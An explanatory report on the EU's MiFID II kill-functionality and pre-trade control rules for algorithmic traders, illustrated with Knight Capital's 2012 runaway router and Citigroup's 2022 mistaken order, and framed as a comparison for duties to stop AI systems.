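# The kill functionality required of algorithmic traders under MiFID II, and what it shows about duties to stop AI systems

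## How algorithmic trading works and which EU rules govern it

Algorithmic trading is the buying and selling of shares, bonds, derivatives and other financial instruments with computer programs that set some or all of the terms of each order. The EU's main law on it is MiFID II, the second Markets in Financial Instruments Directive (Directive 2014/65/EU), which covers both trading firms and trading venues. Since January 2018 the EU rules have required firms that trade by algorithm to have a "kill functionality", meaning the ability to cancel immediately, in an emergency, any or all of the unexecuted orders they have sent to a venue. The rules also require automatic limits, monitoring and testing. Lawmakers have since begun to write stop duties for AI systems too, which require that someone be able to halt an automated system while it is running. The trading rules serve here only as a comparison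 for those duties, because AI-based trading is not currently a high-risk use under the EU's AI Act.

Much European trading falls under these rules. For its *MiFID II/MiFIR review report on Algorithmic Trading* (2021), the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), the EU's markets regulator, collected figures for 2018 and 2019 from 52 venues in 24 countries. High-frequency trading made up around 60% of share trading volume. In this form of algorithmic trading, a firm uses infrastructure built for speed and sends, on average, at least two messages a second in one instrument or four a second across a venue. Bond trading was almost wholly non-algorithmic until mid-2019. Slower algorithms then jumped to around 80% of it in the third quarter, a change so abrupt that the figure should be treated with some caution. About 70% of derivatives trades were still non-algorithmic at the end of 2019.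 By February 2026, ESMA was describing professional trading without algorithms as an exception.

### The life of an order

Suppose a fund wants to buy 100,000 of a company's shares, which trade at about €10 each. An order is an instruction to buy or sell a stated quantity of a financial instrument, usually with a limit on the price. A venue is a market, such as a stock exchange, that brings together the orders of many buyers and sellers under one set of rules.

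*Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2016), the European Commission's detailed technical rules for firms, which lawyers call RTS 6, separates investment decision algorithms, which determine what to buy or sell, from order execution algorithms, which determine how to carry out the decision. Both may run before an order reaches the venue. In the invented case, a decision algorithm has picked the share, and an execution algorithm must buy 100,000 of it without driving up the price. If the firm showed the whole quantity at once, sellers would raise their prices, so the algorithm splits it into, say, 200 pieces of 500 shares and sends them out over the day. The whole quantity is called the parent order, and the pieces are called child orders.

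Each child order first goes through the firm's own pre-trade controls, which automatically check things like price and size and can block the order. If the order passes, it goes to the venue under the firm's trading code. Some clients send orders under their broker's code instead, which is called direct electronic access. The venue then runs its own checks and adds the order to its order book, a running list of unmatched buy and sell orders with the best prices first.

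Suppose the cheapest sellers in the book offer 300 shares at €10.00 and another 600 at €10.02, and the child order is to buy 500 shares at no more than €10.00. The venue matches 300 shares at once. The other 200 stay in the book as an unexecuted order. A new seller may fill that order, or the firm may cancel it.

Many of the sellers in such a book are market makers, firms that offer to buy and sell the same instrument at the same time and earn the difference between the two prices. Under Article 17 of MiFID II, a firm that trades by algorithm on its own account is pursuing a market making strategy when its two-way quotes are firm, comparable in size and competitive in price, and regularly supply the market with liquidity. Liquidity is how easily a trader can buy or sell a given quantity without moving the price much, and at any moment it depends largely on other people's unexecuted orders.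 An emergency stop that cancels all of a market maker's quotes protects the firm but leaves fewer orders in the book, which makes it harder for others to trade without moving the price.

The 300 executed shares are now part of the firm's position, meaning what it owns or owes as a result of its trades, and cancelling the order for the remaining 200 does not change that. If the firm discovers a fault after 40 child orders have executed in full, it can cancel any orders still in the book, but it already owns 20,000 shares, worth about €200,000, and can get rid of them only by trading again.

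### What counts as algorithmic trading

Article 4(1)(39) of MiFID II defines algorithmic trading as trading in which a computer algorithm automatically determines individual parameters of orders "with limited or no human intervention". These parameters include whether to place the order, its timing, price and quantity, and how to manage it after submission. The definition excludes systems that only route orders to venues, confirm them, process them without setting any parameter, or process completed trades.

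A firm still trades by algorithm if a trader approves each order before it goes to the venue, according to ESMA's *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026), because the approval does not change the fact that an algorithm set a parameter. On ESMA's reading, the firm falls outside the definition only if people set all the individual parameters. The law firm Macfarlanes, in *Algorithmic trading and artificial intelligence*, calls this interpretation wide and warns firms that it could cover even basic automated processing of orders.

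ESMA's reading is broad and leaves the phrase "limited or no human intervention" with little effect, but binding law supports it. Article 18 of Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/565, which elaborates the definition, treats human intervention as limited or absent whenever a system following preset parameters makes a decision at any stage of creating, routing or executing an order. This remains true even if a person approves the order before it is sent. A firm therefore cannot use human approval as a substitute for limits, monitoring and a kill functionality.

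The definition is less clear at its limits. ESMA accepts that an algorithm that only alerts a trader to an opportunity is not algorithmic trading, provided that the execution is not algorithmic either. But its list of covered activities includes machine-learning strategies that influence how other algorithms set order parameters, even if they take no direct part in execution. Supervisors will have to examine how each firm has connected its systems to decide whether a signal informs a person or influences an order.

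The definition also covers simple programs, including an algorithm that only slices a parent order and a "smart" router that sets anything beyond the choice of venue. *Regulating algorithmic trading in the new capital markets* (2020), an Oxford thesis, argues that the EU regime nonetheless rests on the misconception that simpler execution algorithms carry less risk than other algorithms. The invented order gives this argument some support. If the execution algorithm loses count of what it has already bought, it can go on sending child orders indefinitely, even if the decision to buy was sound.

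ESMA reads Article 17 as covering only trading on venues, not over-the-counter trading, in which two parties deal directly with each other. Before its 2021 report, ESMA consulted on extending some of the duties, including kill functionality, to systematic internalisers, which are firms that fill client orders from their own book outside any venue. Most of the banks and brokers that replied opposed this, arguing that a faulty quote outside a venue endangers only the firm that made it. Other respondents, including trading venues, wanted the rules to apply more widely.

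### The layers of law

The top layer of EU financial law is the directive, which the European Parliament and the Council adopt and each member state must turn into national law. Delegated regulations rank below it but apply directly in every member state. For the trading rules, ESMA drafts technical standards and the Commission adopts them as delegated regulations. RTS 6 is one of these, and RTS 7 is a parallel regulation for venues.

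The kill functionality belongs to this second layer. Article 17 of the directive requires effective systems and risk controls in general terms, but does not expressly require firms to be able to cancel orders. Article 12 of RTS 6 does. It is equally binding on firms, but the Commission could change it without amending the directive.

Everything further down is interpretation. ESMA issues guidelines, and national authorities must either comply with them or explain why they do not. It also publishes questions and answers, such as the one about algorithms that only alert a trader, and supervisory briefings, which aim to make the practice of national authorities more consistent. ESMA describes its 2026 briefing as non-binding and outside the "comply or explain" procedure. A firm that disagrees with ESMA about human approval therefore breaks no rule merely by ignoring the briefing, but it risks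 its national authority, and eventually a court, reading the directive as ESMA does. The law firm CMS, in *ESMA Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU*, advises firms to treat the briefing as a clear statement of what supervisors expect, which seems prudent.

### What Articles 17 and 48 require

Article 17 requires a firm to keep its trading systems resilient, give them enough capacity and appropriate limits, and prevent erroneous orders and anything else that could contribute to a disorderly market. The firm must test and monitor its systems, plan for their failure, keep records and notify the authorities that it trades by algorithm. Market makers must quote for a set share of trading hours, except in exceptional circumstances, and a broker that gives clients direct electronic access is responsible for their compliance. Article 48 of *Directive 2014/65/EU* of the European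 Parliament and the Council (2014) places corresponding duties on trading venues. Venues must withstand peak loads and severe market stress, reject orders that exceed preset thresholds or are clearly erroneous, and be able to halt or constrain trading after a large price move. They must also make their members test their algorithms, limit the ratio of unexecuted orders to transactions, slow the flow of orders when capacity runs short, and be able to stop a direct-access client's orders separately from the broker's own. Members must flag each algorithmic order so that the venue can identify the algorithm that produced it and the person who initiated it.

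### When the rules came about, and why

Given the dates, these rules can be only partly a response to two American accidents, the flash crash of 2010 and the losses of the broker Knight Capital in 2012.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 6 May 2010 | Flash crash: US share prices plunge and largely recover within the same afternoon |
| 3 November 2010 | The US Securities and Exchange Commission adopts the Market Access Rule, which requires risk controls of brokers with access to a venue |
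| 20 October 2011 | The European Commission proposes MiFID II |
| 24 February 2012 | ESMA issues its first guidelines on automated trading |
| 1 August 2012 | Knight Capital's systems send unintended orders for about 45 minutes |
| 15 May 2014 | The Parliament and the Council sign MiFID II |
| 28 September 2015 | ESMA submits its draft of RTS 6, after a consultation that opened in December 2014 |
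| 19 July 2016 | The Commission adopts RTS 6 |
| 3 January 2018 | MiFID II and RTS 6 begin to apply |

The flash crash came before every European text in the table and could have influenced all of them. Citibank told clients in a publication that the objective of the rules on firms was to contain such events, but this is the bank's interpretation, not the legislators' own account. The American rule originated earlier than its date suggests, because the Securities and Exchange Commission proposed it in January 2010, some months before the crash.

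Knight Capital's losses in August 2012 cannot have prompted Article 17, because the Commission's draft of the article dates from October 2011. Dave Cliff, a computer scientist at the University of Bristol, records in *Market making obligations and algorithmic trading systems* that he had finished an earlier report on that draft in January 2012. He thought that recent adverse market events had probably motivated the article. Knight's losses could still have influenced later stages. The legislators negotiated MiFID II for almost two years after the losses, and ESMA did not open its consultation on RTS 6 until more than two years after them. Anyone drafting a duty to cancel orders at that time would have known about Knight.

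The official reasons are more general. Recital 62 of MiFID II first credits trading technology with wider participation, more liquidity and narrower spreads, then lists its risks: large volumes of orders that overload venues, algorithms that send duplicate or erroneous orders, overreaction to market events, and market abuse. Recital 63 adds that a combination of measures, some for firms and some for venues, best mitigates these risks. The explanatory memorandum to RTS 6, printed with the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation* (2016), refers to the increased use of technology and recent developments in it. Recital 9 of RTS 6, on the kill functionality, contains only the practical remark that a firm must know which algorithm, trader or client is behind an order to withdraw orders effectively. Neither the memorandum nor the recitals of RTS 6 mention Knight or the flash crash.

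EU institutions sometimes name the events they are responding to. The European Parliament and Council's 2024 directive amending Directive 2014/65/EU cites the 2022 energy crisis as the reason for new standards on trading halts, and ESMA presents its 2024 review of pre-trade controls as a follow-up to the 2022 flash crash in the Nordic markets. RTS 6 does not mention Knight, which counts only slightly against a direct link, since drafters can learn from an accident without citing it. The phrase "duplicative or erroneous orders" fairly describes what went wrong at Knight, but that resemblance does not establish a cause, so Knight's losses are better evidence of how such controls fail than of why the EU adopted them.

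## Knight Capital's 45 minutes of unintended trading, 1 August 2012

Knight Capital was a broker and market maker in Jersey City that carried out about a tenth of trading in listed US shares. On 1 August 2012, a software fault made it trade billions of dollars' worth of shares by accident in about 45 minutes. It lost more than $460 million, roughly two and a half times the $187 million it had earned before tax in 2011, according to Knight Capital Group's *Form 10-K*.

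The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC)'s *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013) gives the fullest account of the failure. Knight settled the case without admitting or denying the findings, so no court tested them. Press reports from the week of the failure add some detail about the timing, part of it from unnamed people.

### The old code and the new code

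The fault was in SMARS, an automated router that received parent orders from the rest of Knight's trading platform and sent child orders to the venues. In July 2012 Knight was preparing SMARS for the Retail Liquidity Program, a new system at the New York Stock Exchange for individual investors' orders. The program was due to start on 1 August, about a month after the SEC had approved it. Fortune's *In Knight Capital fiasco, a flurry of rule changes* (2012) counted 35 changes to the exchange's trading rules that year, which kept firms busy updating their systems. Haste may have contributed to the unintended trading, although the SEC did not name it as a cause.

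Knight meant the new code to replace the code for Power Peg, a function it had stopped using in 2003 but had left on its servers. An order could still activate Power Peg through a flag, a yes-or-no marker attached to the order. Knight's programmers reused this flag for the new program. This was safe only if they removed the old code from every server, because a "yes" would start Power Peg on any server that still had it.

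Power Peg had also lost its stopping mechanism. When Knight still used Power Peg, a counter tracked the shares executed for each parent order, and the code stopped sending child orders once the parent order was filled. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to an earlier point in the SMARS code and did not retest Power Peg. After that, Power Peg would have responded to a parent order for 500 shares by buying 500, then another 500, and so on for as long as it ran.

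From 27 July 2012, Knight copied the new code onto the SMARS servers in stages. A technician missed one of the eight servers. Nobody else checked the work, and Knight had no written procedure requiring a second person to check it.

### From the opening bell to 10:15

When the market opened at 9:30, seven servers handled the flagged orders correctly. On the eighth, the flag started Power Peg, which rapidly sent child orders without regard to how many shares Knight had already bought or sold. Another part of Knight's order system recorded that the parent orders had been filled, but that information never reached SMARS.

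The faulty code processed 212 parent orders, all of them small retail orders. SMARS turned these into millions of child orders and obtained over 4 million executions in 154 stocks, for more than 397 million shares. That averages about 1,480 executions a second, about 18,900 executions per parent order and roughly 100 shares per execution; these averages are calculated here, not reported by the SEC. The pace was uneven. *Trading Program Ran Amok, With No ‘Off’ Switch* (Silver-Greenberg, Popper and De La Merced, 2012), in the New York Times, compared that morning's volume on the exchange with the average of the previous seven days. Volume was 12% higher in the first minute and 116% higher in the third. The excess peaked at 9:58 and had nearly disappeared by 10:15.

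By the time the orders stopped, Knight owned about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares in 80 stocks (a net long position). In 74 other stocks, it had sold about $3.15 billion of shares that it did not own and would have to buy back (a net short position). In 75 of the stocks, Knight accounted for more than 20% of the trading volume and contributed to price moves of more than 5%. In 37 of those, it accounted for more than half the volume and the price moved by more than 10%.

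The erroneous orders had pushed many share prices up, and Popper (2012) reported in *Knight Capital Says Trading Glitch Cost It $440 Million* that Knight appeared to have lost its money when it sold the overvalued shares back at lower prices. The exchange reviewed trading in 148 stocks but cancelled trades in only six, according to The Trade, a financial magazine. On 2 August Knight Capital Group (2012) announced that it had traded out of the entire position at a loss of about $440 million. Goldman Sachs had agreed to buy the accumulated shares at a discount, according to people who spoke to Silver-Greenberg and colleagues. Finextra's *Knight Capital reports $389.9 million loss on technology glitch* gives a later figure of $461.1 million, taken from the firm's quarterly results, which includes related costs. Both figures are around 7% of the combined positions (again calculated from the reported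 amounts). Cancelling the remaining open orders at 10:15 would not have removed any of those positions.

The loss nearly destroyed Knight Capital Group. Customers and trading partners lost confidence, and the firm said that the resulting cash shortage would have threatened its ability to operate if it had not acted immediately. On 6 August a group of investors agreed to provide $400 million in return for stock convertible into 73% of the company. This essentially gave them control, according to Associated Press' *Knight Capital's software snag causes big 3Q loss* (2012).

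### Warnings and limits that did not stop the orders

The first warning came at about 8:01, an hour and a half before the market opened. As SMARS processed orders for pre-market trading, an internal system began sending automatic e-mails that named SMARS and gave the error as "Power Peg disabled". A group of staff received 97 of them by the 9:30 opening. Knight had not designed the e-mails as alerts, and staff did not generally read them when they arrived. Nobody acted on them before the opening or used them afterwards to find the fault.

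Knight had automatic controls against erroneous orders in its customer interface, its order management system and its system for executing customer orders internally. But orders passed through all of these before they reached the SMARS router, and the 212 parent orders were valid at that point. The error arose inside the router, and Knight had no adequate check between the router and the market. The SEC gave the example of a control that compares the orders leaving the router with those entering it. Such a control could have detected thousands of child orders for one small parent order without any information about Power Peg.

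SMARS did have a price cap, which limited the price of a parent order, and so of its child orders, to no more than 9.5% above the best offer for a purchase or no less than 9.5% below the best bid for a sale, measured when SMARS received the parent order. The cap could not stop repeated orders at prices within that range. It also did not cover orders for the exchange's opening auction that Knight received before the opening, including the 212 parent orders.

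The account limit is the most striking case because Knight's systems were already separating out the unwanted trades. Executions that the systems could not match to the unfilled part of a parent order went into a holding account called the 33 Account. Knight had set a $2 million limit on this account but had not connected it to anything that could block orders. By the end, the positions from the incident were more than 3,000 times the limit. At the morning's average pace, they would have passed it in about one second, though it probably took somewhat longer because trading started more slowly (both figures are calculated for this report). Knight could have built an automatic stop, since one of its trading groups already had strategies that shut down when their losses or profits passed a limit.

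Senior staff saw the positions accumulating in the 33 Account when the market opened. They were using PMON, Knight's main risk-monitoring tool, which displayed positions after execution. PMON gave no automatic alerts and did not display limits, so staff had to remember the limit to see that Knight had exceeded it. It also fell behind and produced inaccurate reports when volumes were high, as they were that morning. Because the 33 Account held positions from several sources, staff could not quickly work out where the new ones came from.

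### The attempted repair

Knight had no procedures to guide its staff in a serious incident. It relied mainly on its technology team, which tried to find and fix the fault while SMARS stayed connected to the market and kept sending orders.

In one attempt, the team uninstalled the new code from the seven servers where it was working correctly. This was understandable, because the trouble had started the day the new code went live, and restoring the previous version is a common response to a bad update. But the previous version contained Power Peg, so further parent orders arriving with the flag still set to "yes" activated that faulty code on those seven servers too.

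The repair therefore made the problem worse, but the SEC did not say when it happened or how much of the loss it caused. Trading volume rose until 9:58, which would fit Knight uninstalling the code in the first half hour, but this is only a guess.

The team also had outside warnings. Duncan Niederauer, the exchange's chief executive, said the exchange contacted Knight within minutes of the opening. A press report quoted on Slashdot, a technology news site, put the call at about 9:35. Its unnamed sources said that Knight's traders and supervisors struggled to find the fault, and that the exchange called several times before deciding to shut the firm off. The SEC wrote only that Knight stopped sending the orders, so it is unclear who ended the incident.

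Several traders told Silver-Greenberg and colleagues that they could not understand why Knight had not simply switched the system off. Knight's role as a market maker explains little of the delay. Bernard Donefer, a professor of information systems, told Fortune's *Why Knight won't be the only one* (2012) that market makers have to stay in the market when other fast traders can pause, but the same article mentions an exception for major errors. Knight also would not have had to stop all its trading. SMARS accounted for 1% or more of trading in listed US shares and the whole firm for about 10%, so disconnecting the router might have interrupted only around a tenth of Knight's business. But staff would first have had to know that SMARS was at fault, and the clearest evidence was in the e-mails that nobody had read.

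Thomas Joyce, Knight's chief executive, later objected to kill switches operated by the market because they might stop all of a firm's trading when only one area was affected. IEEE Spectrum's *“Knuckleheads” in IT Responsible for Errant Trading, Knight Capital CEO Claims* found this an interesting position for a firm whose software had no effective kill switch. Joyce's objection is reasonable up to a point, but it supports a more selective switch within the firm, which Knight also lacked.

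### The rule that Knight broke

The SEC could act against Knight under an existing rule, the Market Access Rule (Rule 15c3-5), which it had adopted in 2010 with few changes after receiving 47 comment letters. The SEC was particularly concerned about "naked" access, meaning direct electronic access without any prior check by the broker. But the rule also covered brokers that traded for themselves or sent customers' orders through their own systems.

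The SEC's *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (2010), the release that explained the rule, describes a hypothetical accident much like Knight's. An algorithm malfunctions and repeats an order 1,000 times a second, with an average order size of 300 shares at $20 each. If nobody detects the problem for two minutes, the algorithm sends 120,000 orders worth $720 million, and Knight's fault lasted more than twenty times as long.

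Firms had to comply from 14 July 2011, although the SEC postponed some requirements until 30 November. The whole rule had applied for eight months when Knight's router failed. Within days, SEC chair Mary Schapiro said in a statement, reproduced by the law firm CMS, that existing rules already required brokers that trade by computer to check their systems. The table compares the main requirements, from the text in the Code of Federal Regulations (2011), with the SEC's findings.

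| Part of the rule | What it requires | What the SEC found at Knight |
|---|---|---|
| (b) | Controls and procedures "reasonably designed" to manage the risks of market access, with a written description | No adequate procedures for installing code, for unused code or for incidents; an incomplete and partly inaccurate description |
| (c)(1)(i) | Rejection of orders that would exceed preset credit or capital limits, including a total for the firm | No firm-wide capital limit that could block orders |
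| (c)(1)(ii) | Rejection of orders outside price or size limits, singly or over a short period, and of apparent duplicates | No adequate check between SMARS and the market |
| (e)(1) | A review of the controls at least once a year | Reviews that did not adequately consider a malfunction in SMARS |
| (e)(2) | Yearly certification by the chief executive that the controls comply | A certificate stating only that Knight had "processes" to comply |

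The Market Access Rule does not mention a kill switch, but the SEC found that Knight needed clear guidance on "when to disconnect a malfunctioning system from the market", basing this on the general duty in paragraph (b). It also used that duty to criticise how Knight installed code and failed to retest it. The law firm WilmerHale remarked in *Knight Capital Settles Rule 15c3-5 Violations with SEC, Agrees to Pay* that some of these findings seemed to evoke Regulation SCI, a proposal on the systems of certain market participants that the SEC had not yet adopted and that would not have covered brokers in general. The SEC had issued no formal guidance on the Market Access Rule before the Knight order, and its staff published answers to common questions only in April 2014. A broker could fairly have complained that it had no notice of how far paragraph (b) reached, but this would not have saved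 Knight, because paragraph (c) expressly required automatic rejection of orders above a firm-wide limit and Knight had no such control.

Knight had examined its compliance more than once without finding this gap. In its first assessment, before the rule applied, it mostly listed its existing controls and confirmed that they worked as intended. It did not consider what would happen if SMARS malfunctioned. In October 2011 a Knight trading desk kept using test data after a weekend exercise, generated false quotes on Monday morning and lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight changed the system concerned and added an item to a checklist, but did not broadly consider whether its other systems could also send erroneous orders. In March 2012 eight senior employees signed statements in support of the chief executive's certificate. They and the chief executive all believed that Knight complied with the rule.

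The settlement, which the SEC (2013) announced as its first enforcement action under the rule, included a $12 million penalty, a censure and an order to commit no further violations. Knight also had to hire an independent consultant to review how it developed software, limited its orders and responded to incidents. The SEC found that Knight had broken separate rules on short sales as well, because many of the accidental orders sold shares that Knight had neither borrowed nor located. The penalty was less than 3% of what the accident had cost, so the prospect of such a fine can have added little to Knight's incentive to prevent such an accident. The rule could have helped by listing specific controls for the firm to check itself against, such as the counter in the later EU rules that disables a system after a set number of repeated executions.

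## Limits that block orders before they leave the firm

Article 15 of RTS 6 lists the automatic checks that a firm must run on its orders before they reach a venue. The European Commission named the controls but set no figures, so each firm decides what counts as an "uncommonly large" order or an "excessive" number of messages. Most of the controls block individual orders and let the firm's other trading continue, but the execution throttle switches off a whole trading system.

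| Control | What the firm measures | What triggers it | What happens next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price collar, 15(1)(a) | The price of each order, singly and over a set period | A price outside the range for that instrument | The system blocks or cancels the order |
| Maximum order value, 15(1)(b) | Quantity multiplied by price | An uncommonly large value | The order does not enter the order book |
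| Maximum order volume, 15(1)(c) | The number of shares or contracts | An uncommonly large quantity | The order does not enter the order book |
| Message limit, 15(1)(d) | Messages that submit, change or cancel orders | An excessive number of messages | The system holds back further messages |
| Execution throttle, 15(3) | How many times the firm has applied a trading strategy | A preset number of repeated executions | The trading system shuts off until a designated staff member turns it back on |
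| Market and credit limits, 15(4) and (5) | The exposure of a client, instrument, trader, desk or the whole firm | An order that risks breaching the firm's threshold | The system blocks or cancels the order |

### How each control works

The effect of a price collar depends on which price the firm measures from. Suppose a share trades at €10.00, and the firm blocks any purchase at more than 5% above the latest price. A faulty algorithm buys repeatedly, pushing the price up by 1% each time. Every order is within 5% of the latest price, so they all pass, and after ten purchases the share costs about €11.05. Article 15 requires collars that work over a specified period as well as order by order, which can prevent this. For example, a collar that also measured from the starting price would block every purchase above €10.50.

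Value and volume limits overlap, but a firm needs both. If a trader adds two zeros to an order for 500 shares at €0.20, the order becomes 50,000 shares worth only €10,000. It might pass a value limit, but a volume limit set for that share could block it. An oversized order for a very expensive share might pass a volume limit but exceed a value limit, because even a modest number of shares can be worth millions.

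Message limits can catch an algorithm that submits and cancels orders in a loop without trading, and so never builds up a position. They also protect the venue from overload. But cancellations count as messages too, and Article 15 makes no exception for emergencies. A firm that applied its message limit rigidly could hold back the cancellations it needed to withdraw its orders, so it should design the limit to let those cancellations through.

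The execution throttle automatically shuts the trading system off when the count of repeated executions reaches a preset number, and the system stays off until a designated staff member re-enables it. Nobody has to notice the fault, find its cause or decide to stop. If the staff are confused or absent, trading remains stopped, whereas Knight's router kept trading while its staff looked for the fault. A throttle does not close the positions that have already built up. Article 15 also does not specify what the designated person must check before restarting, so someone under pressure to resume trading could restart a system that is still faulty. ESMA expects firms to have written procedures for what to do after a throttle triggers.

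ESMA also accepts that a throttle may not be relevant to strategies without preset repeated execution. In that case, the firm can leave it out and justify the omission in its annual self-assessment. Firms should use this exception cautiously, because a fault can make a program execute repeatedly even if it wasn't designed to.

Market and credit limits restrict the firm's total exposure. Market risk is the risk of losing money when prices move, and credit risk is the risk that a client or trading partner fails to pay. The firm must base these limits on factors such as its capital, strategy, experience and tolerance for risk, and adjust them as prices and liquidity change. It must also block a trader's order for an instrument if it knows the trader has no permission to trade that instrument.

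Article 15(2) requires the firm to count each order towards its price, size and message limits as soon as it sends the order. If the firm waited until the venue reported an execution, the algorithm could send hundreds more orders before the limits took the first one into account.

The controls apply to every order that an algorithmic trader sends to a venue, however small. ESMA includes market makers' quotes because others can trade against them immediately. It expects firms not to rely solely on the venue's controls. A broker that offers direct electronic access must put its clients' orders through controls separate from the clients' own, and only the broker may change the limits in those controls.

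### Hard blocks and soft blocks

ESMA's 2026 briefing explains what Article 15 of RTS 6 requires using the terms "hard block" and "soft block", which do not appear in RTS 6 itself. A hard block stops an order, and the trader cannot override it. A soft block has a lower threshold and warns the trader, who may then override it. If a firm sets a soft block at €1 million and a hard block at €5 million, an order for €800,000 passes without a warning, one for €2 million triggers a warning, and one for €6 million is stopped.

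ESMA considers hard blocks mandatory for price, value, volume, messages and repeated executions, and strongly recommends adding soft blocks. It does not count a block as hard if the trader or the trading desk can lift it. A trader should also not be able to avoid a hard block by splitting the refused order into smaller ones. ESMA recommends that overriding a soft block should take some effort, such as re-entering the order details. Repeated soft blocks should also alert the staff who monitor trading in real time.

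Sometimes a firm wants to send an order that its controls have blocked, perhaps because a client really does want to sell an unusually large holding. Article 15(6) allows this for a specific trade, temporarily and in exceptional circumstances. The risk management function must verify the order and a designated individual must authorise it. ESMA's guidance seems somewhat stricter, since it expects a thorough review of the limit itself before a trader overrides a hard block, even with someone else's consent. A firm could satisfy both by having risk staff review the order and the limit together, but the client's order may lose value in the time this takes.

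### Parent orders and child orders

Limits on individual orders work poorly when an algorithm slices a large order into small ones. ESMA expects firms to apply value or volume limits to both the parent order and the child orders, and to check the cumulative total of the child orders against the parent. ESMA says the cumulative check is meant to prevent possible loops in the executing algorithm.

Suppose a trader wants to buy 1,000 shares, and an algorithm splits this parent order into ten child orders of 100. The firm allows at most 500 shares in a child order and 5,000 in a parent order. After the tenth child order has executed, the algorithm loses count and continues to buy 100 shares every second. Each new order is under the 500-share limit, so without a cumulative check they all pass, and after an hour the firm has bought about 360,000 shares too many. A cumulative check adds the eleventh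 child order to the 1,000 shares already bought and blocks it because the total of 1,100 exceeds the parent order.

The other two limits are still necessary, because each catches a mistake that the cumulative check would miss:

| Mistake | Child limit of 500 | Parent limit of 5,000 | Cumulative check |
|---|---|---|---|
| The algorithm keeps buying after it has bought 1,000 shares | Passes | Passes | Blocks |
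| The algorithm sends all 1,000 shares as one child order | Blocks | Passes | Passes |
| The trader types 100,000 instead of 1,000 | Passes | Blocks | Passes |

ESMA does not specify how to calculate the cumulative total. If three of the ten child orders expire without executing, the algorithm has bought only 700 shares and may properly send three more orders, but a check that counted every order ever sent would block them. The firm should add the shares it has bought, the shares in orders that are still open and the shares in the new order. It should also keep this count outside the algorithm, so that a fault in the algorithm does not also disable the check.

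### Which limits would have stopped Knight's orders

Controls like those in RTS 6 would have had to sit between Knight's faulty router and the market to block the router's orders. RTS 6 itself did not exist in August 2012 and would not have applied to Knight's American business.

Maximum order values and volumes would not have blocked Knight's orders, because the executions averaged about 100 shares and nothing suggests that individual child orders were unusually large. A check on traders' permissions would also have let the orders through, because Knight was allowed to trade these shares.

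Knight's own price cap did not cover the 212 parent orders. A price collar that did would have helped in some stocks, but only after the price had moved a long way. The SEC reported price moves of more than 10%, with Knight's orders dominating trading, in only 37 of the 154 stocks.

The value of a message limit would have depended on how it was set. Knight's executions averaged nearly ten a second in each affected stock, so the router must have sent at least that many messages. That rate is excessive for a handful of small retail orders, but it might be normal for a market maker that constantly updates its quotes. A limit for the whole firm might have missed the fault, while one set for each parent order or based on the router's usual activity would probably have caught it.

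An execution throttle would very likely have stopped the router. Each parent order produced an average of about seven executions a second that morning. At that rate, a throttle set at 1,000 executions per parent order would have triggered after about two and a half minutes, and one that counted all the router's faulty executions together would have triggered in about a second. But the throttle would have had to be separate from the old code, so that Knight could not disable it by accident, as it had disabled the code's own counter.

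Exposure limits would also have worked if they had been able to block orders, which the $2 million limit on Knight's holding account could not do. The SEC found that Knight's position limits for some trading groups ignored outstanding orders, so the positions measured against those limits understated what the firm might soon own.

The cumulative check in ESMA's briefing is the closest match for Knight's fault. It would have blocked the first child order that went beyond its parent order, before Knight built up any significant unwanted position. ESMA published this expectation in 2026, more than twelve years after the SEC suggested comparing the orders leaving Knight's router with those entering it.

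### Citigroup's mistaken basket, 2 May 2022

Knight's fault was in its software and did not change the original orders. At Citigroup Global Markets, the bank's London trading firm, a trader entered an order about 7,600 times too large. The firm had both hard and soft blocks, so the case is useful for comparing them.

Two British regulators investigated. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) supervises conduct in financial markets, and the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) supervises the soundness of banks and large investment firms. The FCA's *Final Notice* (2024) and the PRA's *Final Notice* (2024) give largely the same account. Both regulators enforced British rules that, like Article 17 of MiFID II, require effective controls to prevent erroneous orders.

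The trader wanted to sell a basket of European shares worth $58 million to offset part of the risk the firm faced from a client's trade. The trading screen had one field for the value of the basket and another for the number of units of a share index. The trader typed 58 million into the units field. Each unit was worth about $7,684, so the system created a basket of 349 orders worth $444 billion.

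A missing data feed then hid the mistake. The trader checked a field that normally displayed the basket's value, but without the feed the system used a price of minus one. It multiplied 58 million by minus one and displayed −58,000,000, which looked like the intended sale of $58 million. Other fields displayed the correct value, but the trader did not check them.

At 8:56 a single pop-up window presented 711 warnings, 65 of them from hard blocks and the rest from soft blocks. Only the first 18 lines were visible without scrolling. The firm had set the following limits:

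- Hard blocks on any single order above $2 billion or 200 million shares.
- Soft blocks on any single order above $50 million or above 30% of the stock's average daily trading volume.
- A soft block on any basket above $100 million in total.

The soft block on the whole basket should have given the clearest warning, but because of the missing data, its message was that the system could not find the basket's value. That message was at the bottom of the list, and the trader overrode all the soft warnings with a button without reading through them. A final window showed the value of the remaining orders as about $196 billion, and the trader clicked "OK".

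The hard blocks stopped 58 orders, and the trading system refused another seven because data was missing or markets were closed for a holiday. The other 284 orders went to an algorithm that was meant to sell the shares gradually over the day, in line with the usual pattern of trading volume.

| What happened to the orders | Number of orders | Value |
|---|---|---|
| The trader entered the basket | 349 | $444 billion |
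| Hard blocks stopped orders on entry | 58 | $248 billion |
| The trading system refused orders | 7 | $7 billion |
| Further controls suspended orders after selling had begun | 242 | $163 billion |
| No control suspended the orders | 42 | $24.6 billion |

The algorithm had sold $1.4 billion of shares in 13 countries by the time the trader noticed the error and cancelled the basket at 9:10. This was about 0.3% of the basket but 24 times the intended sale. An index of European shares outside Britain fell to just over 4% below its previous close within five minutes after selling began. Several national indices also dropped briefly. The firm lost $48 million.

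The countries included Denmark, Finland, Norway and Sweden, and the date matches the Nordic flash crash that led ESMA to examine pre-trade controls. The FCA wrote that Citigroup's sales "coincided" with the fall in the indices, without blaming the bank for all of it. The timing and size of the sales make them a likely cause of much of the fall.

The soft blocks did not prevent any of the sales, because the trader could dismiss hundreds of warnings with one click. The law firm Linklaters suggests in *The Citi fat finger fines and UI design* that the window's design may have trained traders to override warnings. Having traders re-enter the order details, as ESMA recommends, might have helped, because typing the amount again would have drawn the trader's attention back to the field that contained the mistake.

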